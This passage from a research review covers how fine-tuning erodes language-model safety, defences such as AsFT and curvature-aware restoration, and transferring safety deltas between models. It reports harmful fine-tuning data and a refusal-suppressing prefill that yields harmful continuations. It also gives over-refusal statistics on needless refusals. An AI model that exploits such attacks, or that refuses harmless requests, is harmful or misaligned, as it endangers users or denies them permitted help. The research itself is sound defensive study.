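Another way to study curvature is to move the weights in chosen directions and see when safety fails. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, did this for an alignment direction, which runs from a base model's weights to those of its aligned version, and a harmful direction, which they obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data. They measured how far each model could move before its safety crossed a threshold:

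| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

This shape has been called a narrow safety basin. If safety loss were quadratic, the tolerated distance in each direction would be proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the curvature in that direction, so the harmful direction would have roughly 170 to 4,500 times the curvature of the alignment direction.

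The directions of alignment and harmful fine-tuning were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0006 on Llama-2-7B. Harmful fine-tuning therefore doesn't simply reverse alignment. The safety vector in *LSSF* is a reversed harmful update, so it may not match the direction of alignment.

Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction is what endangers safety. But in their own comparison, random directions were also nearly perpendicular to that direction, with a cosine of 0.0085, and earlier work had found that models stay safe after moderate random changes. So only some perpendicular directions can be dangerous, and the angle doesn't distinguish them from the safe ones.

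Their defence, also called AsFT, nevertheless works well. It penalises the part of each update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. In one test, four models learned to classify news articles from 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models averaged 43.1% unsafe answers and 88.3% accuracy, compared with 7.6% and 87.8% with AsFT. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead did not help. Since nearly all possible movement is perpendicular to any one direction, part of the benefit may come from keeping the weights close to those of the aligned model. Comparing AsFT with a penalty on the whole update would help test this.

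### Curvature-aware restoration

Curvature may be more useful for repairing a model than for predicting damage. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three aligned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general instructions and compared each example's loss before and after. The correlation between the two losses was 0.85 to 0.99 on harmful examples and −0.47 to 0.86 on other data.

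They also moved the weights of a Llama model over a grid in two directions and compared the curvature of the loss surface before and after fine-tuning. By their correlation-based measure, the surface changed by 1.46% for harmful examples and 20.37% for ordinary instructions. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the structure behind safety behaviour largely intact.

These measures are poor indicators of whether a model is still safe. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation on harmful examples was 0.995 after LoRA training, yet unsafe answers had risen from 1.4% to 25.5%. A correlation ignores any change that affects all examples equally, so it can stay at 1 while every harmful answer becomes more probable. The harmful examples also came from HEx-PHI, which contains requests but no answers, so the loss may largely reflect how well a model predicts the wording of harmful requests rather than how likely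 it is to answer them.

The repair method doesn't depend on that interpretation. It looks for an update that raises the loss on harmful text while raising the loss on useful text by at most 0.1. If H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on useful text, the update is

Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harmful

This update has the same form as the best update within the Fisher ellipsoid, but it preserves task performance while the model regains safety, rather than preserving safety while the model learns a task. The method approximates H⁻¹ from recent changes in the gradient because inverting the full matrix is impractical for a model of this size. The main experiments apply it to LoRA weights, but the paper reports that it also works after full fine-tuning, cutting the rate of unsafe answers by 57–75%.

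On Llama-3.1-8B, the method reduced unsafe answers from 25.5% to 3.0%, compared with 8.1% and 11.0% for two defences that restrict LoRA updates. The model's school mathematics score rose from 72.4 to 76.5. Unsafe answers fell from 24.7% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.4% to zero on Llama-2-7B. The repair was weaker later in a response. When a response began with four tokens chosen to prevent a refusal, the repaired Llama-3.1 model continued harmfully in 63.0% of cases, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% before fine-tuning.

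### Safety scores need capability controls

These curvature tests all depend on safety scores, which can be misleading for fine-tuned models. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on five harmless datasets. Four datasets had checkable answers, so the team could choose the training settings with the highest accuracy, as a developer would. They then tested the models on 1,840 safety questions.

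Some apparent losses of safety were actually losses of coherence. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, the Qwen models often answered safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge rated many of these meaningless responses unsafe. The judge rated 35.8% of responses from the most accurate version of Qwen3-8B unsafe, compared with 6.8% before training. The team recommends also measuring perplexity on the responses to safety questions, because an unusually high value suggests that the text is incoherent.

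The result also depended on when safety was measured. Unsafe answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data and then less common, while accuracy kept improving. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had started. The fourth-power law covers only early training, so this doesn't refute it, but it weighs against treating safety loss as the inevitable result of fine-tuning. The result also varied by test. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

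Springer and colleagues report neither task accuracy nor coherence, so it's hard to tell what the Qwen model's harmfulness score of 3.42 after mathematics training means. Guo and colleagues do report general ability and describe its loss as mild. But full fine-tuning on 100 examples cut the knowledge score (MMLU) of the Llama model with the most refusal training from 63.1 to 47.2, and 5,000 examples cut it to 27.6, close to the 25 expected from guessing. The corresponding scores with LoRA were 65.3 and 63.2. Full fine-tuning therefore damaged much more than refusals, and LoRA may have preserved safety partly because it changed the model less overall. Comparing the methods at equal accuracy on the new task would show how much of the difference is specific to safety.

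## Which safety changes transfer between models of different sizes?

A developer who releases a model in several sizes could save a lot of compute by safety-training only the smallest one and applying the result to the others. A task vector from the small model has the wrong shape for a larger one, but the alignment delta in log-probabilities has one value per token, so it can be added to the log-probabilities of any model with the same vocabulary.

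Weight changes would be hard to transfer even if the shapes matched, because the weights' coordinates are arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged, but a task vector computed before the swap would then change the wrong units. By contrast, the logit for "Sorry" has the same meaning in every model with that token.

### The transfer rule

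Let q be a small reference model, p the same model after safety training, and Q a large reference model. For each next token, the rule is

P(token) ∝ Q(token) × p(token) / q(token)

This means adding the small model's change in logits to the large model's logits. The large model's weights stay the same, but all three models have to run at every step.

At the optimum of KL-regularized training, p/q is the exponential tilt exp(r/β), up to a constant. Multiplying Q by this ratio gives the optimum that the large model would reach with the same reward and the same β. For an example, treat the three responses as single tokens and suppose that the large reference model refuses less often than the small one:

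| Response | q | p | p/q | Q | Product | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.66 |
| Half-answers | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.160 | 0.26 |
| Complies | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.048 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 1.00 | 0.608 | 1.00 |

The same tilt doesn't guarantee the same level of safety in models of different sizes. It raises the odds of refusal against compliance 50-fold in both models, but the large model ends up refusing 66% of the time and the small one 80%, because the large model started with a lower refusal rate. The KL divergence from the reference model also differs, at 1.04 nats for the large model and 0.91 for the small one.

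Applying the rule token by token introduces an error, because the small model's log-ratio for a token depends partly on what the small model would write next. In the version of the example that starts with "Sorry" or "Sure", the small reference model half-answers 37.5% of the time after "Sure". Suppose a large reference model also starts with "Sorry" 20% of the time, but half-answers 87.5% of the time after "Sure". Tilting whole responses would give 68% refusals, while tilting tokens would give 80%, because training made the small model avoid "Sure", which is much less dangerous in the large model. Token-level transfer can therefore cause too many refusals in a large model whose reference responses are already safer.

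### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derived the rule from the KL-regularized objective and called the method emulated fine-tuning. They used it to find out which improvements come from a larger pre-trained model and which from fine-tuning at a larger scale. They added a small model's delta to a large reference model and, separately, a large model's delta to a small one.

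The experiments covered the Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon families, with models from 7 to 180 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the responses to 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum. Adding a small model's delta to a large reference model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models, but less of the gap in helpfulness. Adding a large model's delta to a small reference model mainly improved helpfulness.

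The factuality scores are uncertain because, in a separate check, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether a response contained any factual error. However, when the team reviewed 30 disagreements, it usually sided with GPT-4.

These results suggest that a small model's delta transfers a way of responding, while the facts come mostly from the large reference model. A refusal involves both, since the model has to recognise a harmful request before it can respond appropriately.

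Mitchell and colleagues also identified a problem with improbable tokens. Suppose the small reference model gives a token a probability of 0.00001, and fine-tuning happens to raise this to 0.0005. This would barely affect the small model's output. But if the large reference model gives the token a probability of 0.01, applying the same 50-fold ratio raises it to about 0.34, assuming the other ratios are close to 1.

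One attempt to prevent this used the small fine-tuned model's own probability for any token outside that model's set of most likely tokens. It did not reliably reduce factual errors, which fell from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt at one of three cutoffs but rose to about 0.35 at the other two.

### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the same rule on standard benchmarks in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. They built on DExperts (2021), which added and subtracted the logits of several models. They subtracted the logits of Llama-2-7B from those of its chat version and added the difference to the logits of the 13B and 70B base models. On average, this closed 91.1% of the benchmark gap between the base model and Meta's chat model at 13B, and 88.1% at 70B.

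The averages conceal large differences between tasks. For the 70B model, the results in percent were:

| Test | Small chat model alone | Large base model | With the small model's delta | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Mathematics (GSM) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (TruthfulQA) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
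| Misleading questions, written answers (TruthfulQA) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Toxic continuations (ToxiGen, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The delta closed the whole gap in toxicity but only about half the gap in mathematics. At 13B, toxic continuations fell from 70.4% to 0.1%.

On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability rose most were mostly stylistic, such as "provide", most often in "I cannot provide", and "common", most often in "is a common myth". In mathematics, the probability of the chosen token rose by 0.131 on the left-hand side of equations, where the model sets up a step, but by only 0.056 on the right-hand side, where it writes the result.

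Liu and colleagues also multiplied the delta by factors from 0.2 to 2. Answers became steadily more truthful as the factor rose, but they were most informative at 0.4. They suggest that a stronger delta makes the model decline more questions.

### Models with different vocabularies

The basic rule requires the models to share a vocabulary, so it usually works only within a model family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. A text has the same bytes whichever tokens a model uses.

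The conversion has to account for the many ways a token can continue a piece of text. For the text "hypot", the method finds every valid token sequence that begins with these letters and whose last token ends at or after the "t". It groups these sequences by the byte that follows "hypot" and sums the probabilities in each group. There are few such sequences because the tokenizer fixes all but the last few tokens. The result matches the original model's distribution, except for the small probability the model gives to token sequences its tokenizer would never produce.

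Hayase and colleagues then added the delta between OLMo2-1B and its instruction-tuned version to Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from a different developer. Llama's score for following instructions (AlpacaEval 2) rose from 0.9 to 33.5, the same as the small tuned model's. Its math score (GSM8K) rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, while the small tuned model scored 51.9%.

The base model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test, rose from 27.8% to 59.5%. Since guessing would give about 25%, much of this gain probably came from learning how to answer the questions. The main experiments didn't include a safety test, but they show that a delta can transfer between models with different training data and vocabularies.

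### When should a tilt carry over?

The geometry suggests two conditions for successful transfer. The first is that both reference models give similar probabilities to the tokens that the delta changes. If the small model almost never produces a token, its log-ratio for that token may be mostly noise, and a large model that often produces the token will amplify that noise. Similar probabilities also keep the token-level error small, provided the models continue the text in similar ways.

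The second condition is that the small model's implicit reward must not depend on information that only one of the models has learned. If the small model can't identify a technical question as dangerous, its delta won't favour a refusal, even if the large model can. If the small model instead misclassifies a harmless question as harmful and its delta raises the odds of refusal 50-fold, a large model that would have refused 1% of the time will refuse 34% of the time.

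Two other experiments by Liu and colleagues support the second condition. In the first, they added the delta from a 7B Python specialist to the 70B base model. The combination scored 70.7% on a programming test, barely above the specialist's own 68.9% and far below the 89.2% of a 70B model trained directly. The specialist had already learned most of what the larger base model could contribute, and its delta couldn't transfer what a 70B model would have learned from the same training.

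In the second experiment, the small model had facts that the large one lacked. Training a 7B model on recent news articles raised its accuracy on questions about them by 8.8 percentage points. Adding the delta to GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy by only 2.3 points, but GPT-3.5 started from a much higher score, so the gains are not directly comparable.

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, provide the most detailed evidence on the match between models, although they studied reasoning and not safety. They transferred the effect of reinforcement learning on mathematics between Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how much of the gain from training the large model directly they recovered, on average over six tests:

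| Delta from | Added to | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 14B | 32B | 84.8% |
| 7B | 14B | 83.9% |
| 7B | 32B | 63.4% |

The same 7B delta worked less well on the model that was further away in size. Transfer probably worked at all because reinforcement learning had changed few token choices. On text written by a trained 32B model, the base models' most likely next token matched the actual one at more than 95% of positions. The mismatches were often at points where the trained model checked its work or tried another approach.

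Ouyang and colleagues also compared the deltas of different-sized models on the same text. Recovery was higher for pairs whose deltas had higher cosine similarity, as we would expect if the models had learned similar implicit rewards. But the comparison included few pairs, and larger donor models were also better at mathematics, so similarity may not have been the cause.

Cosine similarity also gives every logit equal weight, even for tokens the large model would never produce. A correlation weighted by the large model's probabilities should predict transfer better, because the KL divergence produced by a small change in the logits depends on the variance of that change under those probabilities.

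### Tests on safety behaviour

The toxicity results fit both conditions. Recognising a list of hateful statements requires little specialist knowledge, and the 13B and 70B base models continued such lists at similar rates, so the 7B base model probably did too. But the small chat model already scored 0.0%, so any method that made the large model imitate it would have done equally well. The delta also included all of Meta's chat training. The experiment therefore shows that the small model's behaviour carried over, but not whether the larger model could tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

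Mitchell and colleagues ran a better test, because they measured harm and helpfulness together. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B to be helpful and another to be harmless, both with DPO, and mixed the implicit rewards in different proportions:

mixed reward = λ × helpfulness reward + (1 − λ) × harmlessness reward

As λ fell from 1 to 0, responses became less harmful and less helpful. Replacing the 7B reference model with the 70B one increased helpfulness at any given rate of harmful responses. GPT-4 judged both helpfulness and harmfulness. The prompts came from the same dataset as the training examples, so the results are evidence only about the kinds of harm covered in training.

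In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) tested a more specific safety behaviour, returning to a refusal after a response has started harmfully. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to do this and combined it with each of three chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their method mixes the two models' probabilities instead of using the small model's log-ratio, which would cancel any weakness that training left unchanged. The combined model therefore inherits the small model's weaknesses as well as its refusals.

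Mixing the two models in a fixed proportion was either too weak to make the large model safer or so strong that it made the model worse at mathematics. Wang and colleagues also report needless refusals, and attribute the problem largely to the difference in capacity between the models. They therefore varied the mixture according to how often the models agreed. The method relied mainly on tokens with a high probability under both models when agreement was high, as on most harmless requests, and also allowed tokens with a high probability under only the small model when agreement was low.

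On the two Llama-2 models, harmful continuations fell from about a third of cases to less than a tenth. Needless refusals on the 7B model rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%, while training that model directly raised them to 29.6%. However, the 13B model's mathematics score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. The small model could supply a refusal but could not reliably identify when the large model needed one, so the method had to estimate this separately.

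The log-ratio can also be used as a training target, so that the small models don't have to run whenever the large one answers. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) trains a large model until its change in log-probability matches the small model's, up to a scale factor. However, any errors in the small model's implicit reward become part of the target.

These experiments support transfer for harms that a small model can detect, but they provide little evidence about requests whose danger only a larger model would detect. None of them compared the small model's safety delta with that of a large model trained on the same data, so we don't know whether similar deltas predict successful transfer for refusals, as they seem to for reasoning. The rule applies whatever the implicit reward favours, so it can transfer harmful changes to a larger model as well as protective ones.

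### Matching coordinates inside the models

Transferring a change in activations or weights from one model to another requires a map between their coordinates. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) learned a map between the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using a linear transformation plus a constant. When a vector that controls refusals in one model was mapped to the other, it had the same effect as a vector computed directly in the second model. This held in both directions, although each measurement averaged only 15 responses.

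*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) took a refusal direction from LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked words, and applied it to Llama-3-8B without a map, but it had no effect. The paper concludes that the direction is specific to diffusion models. However, each model's internal coordinates are arbitrary, which alone could explain the failure, so the experiment doesn't rule out a shared representation of refusal.

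The same problem affects task vectors, even between models of equal size. Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, used two image models with the same architecture but different pre-training data. Adding eight task vectors from one to the other left average accuracy at 51.5%, compared with 51.8% before. They then rotated each layer's update before adding it:

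ΔW_target = Uᵀ ΔW_source U

The matrix U is orthogonal, so it preserves the update's length and rank. With U learned from 100 labelled images per task, accuracy rose to 71.9%, compared with 72.9% from fine-tuning the target model directly on the same images. Because learning U used labels, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the original task vectors. Repeating the experiment with random vectors in their place would help separate their effect from that of the labels.

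### THESEUS and BiCo

Two methods from 2026 calculate the map directly and also work when the models have different widths. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, call theirs THESEUS. It has three steps for each layer:

1. Run the same inputs through both reference models and record the layer's activations as matrices H_A (source) and H_B (target), with one row per token.
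2. Find the matrix T with perpendicular rows of length 1 that brings H_A T closest to H_B. This is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If the singular value decomposition of H_AᵀH_B is UΣVᵀ, the solution is T = UVᵀ.
3. Do this separately for the layer's inputs and outputs, and convert the task vector with τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in.

For example, if the source model's first activation behaves like the target's third, T_in moves the first column of the update to the third. This form applies when the target is wider than the source. When the target is narrower, the map can keep only part of the update.

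Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) changed the second map in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*. Their method, BiCo, matches the layer's inputs by their activations but its outputs by the gradients of the task's loss, because gradient steps combine output errors with input activations.

The main test of both methods transferred eight image-classification tasks from one vision model to a wider one. The table shows the gain in average accuracy, in percentage points:

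| Experiment | Method | Gain from transfer | Gain from full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinaldi and colleagues, up to 1,600 images | THESEUS | 10.7 | 31.6 |
| Son and colleagues, 100 images | THESEUS | 3.8 | 35.2 |
| Son and colleagues, 100 images | BiCo | 18.9 | 35.2 |

The first experiment also chose the best scale for each transferred vector, but the second did not, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. In the first experiment, transferring a random update through the same maps gained at most 0.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the original task vectors, which Kawamoto and colleagues' results had left uncertain.

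Matching gradients was important. When transferring between two image models with the same architecture, Son and colleagues got 79.7% accuracy with both of BiCo's maps and 70.5% with the output map alone. The input map alone gave 61.2%, slightly below the unmodified target model's 62.2%. Before alignment, the two models' activations had very low cosine similarity, but inputs with similar activations in one model tended to have similar activations in the other. Much of the difference between the models was therefore in their coordinates rather than in what they had learned.

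For language, both teams transferred updates from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large. They kept the text encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With 100 examples for both the maps and the classifier, BiCo raised average accuracy from 62.3% to 70.3%, and THESEUS raised it to 65.1%. Rinaldi and colleagues also transferred a summarisation update between two T5 models, which raised the score on a standard measure of overlap with human summaries by 36.5%.

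Neither team tested refusals, where the size of the transferred effect may be harder to control. An orthogonal map preserves a task vector's ordinary length but not its Fisher length, so the same safety vector could cause a much larger or smaller KL divergence in the target model. In image classification, THESEUS's accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% for scaling factors from 1 to 2. For a safety vector, a developer would also have to check how the scale affects refusals of harmless requests.
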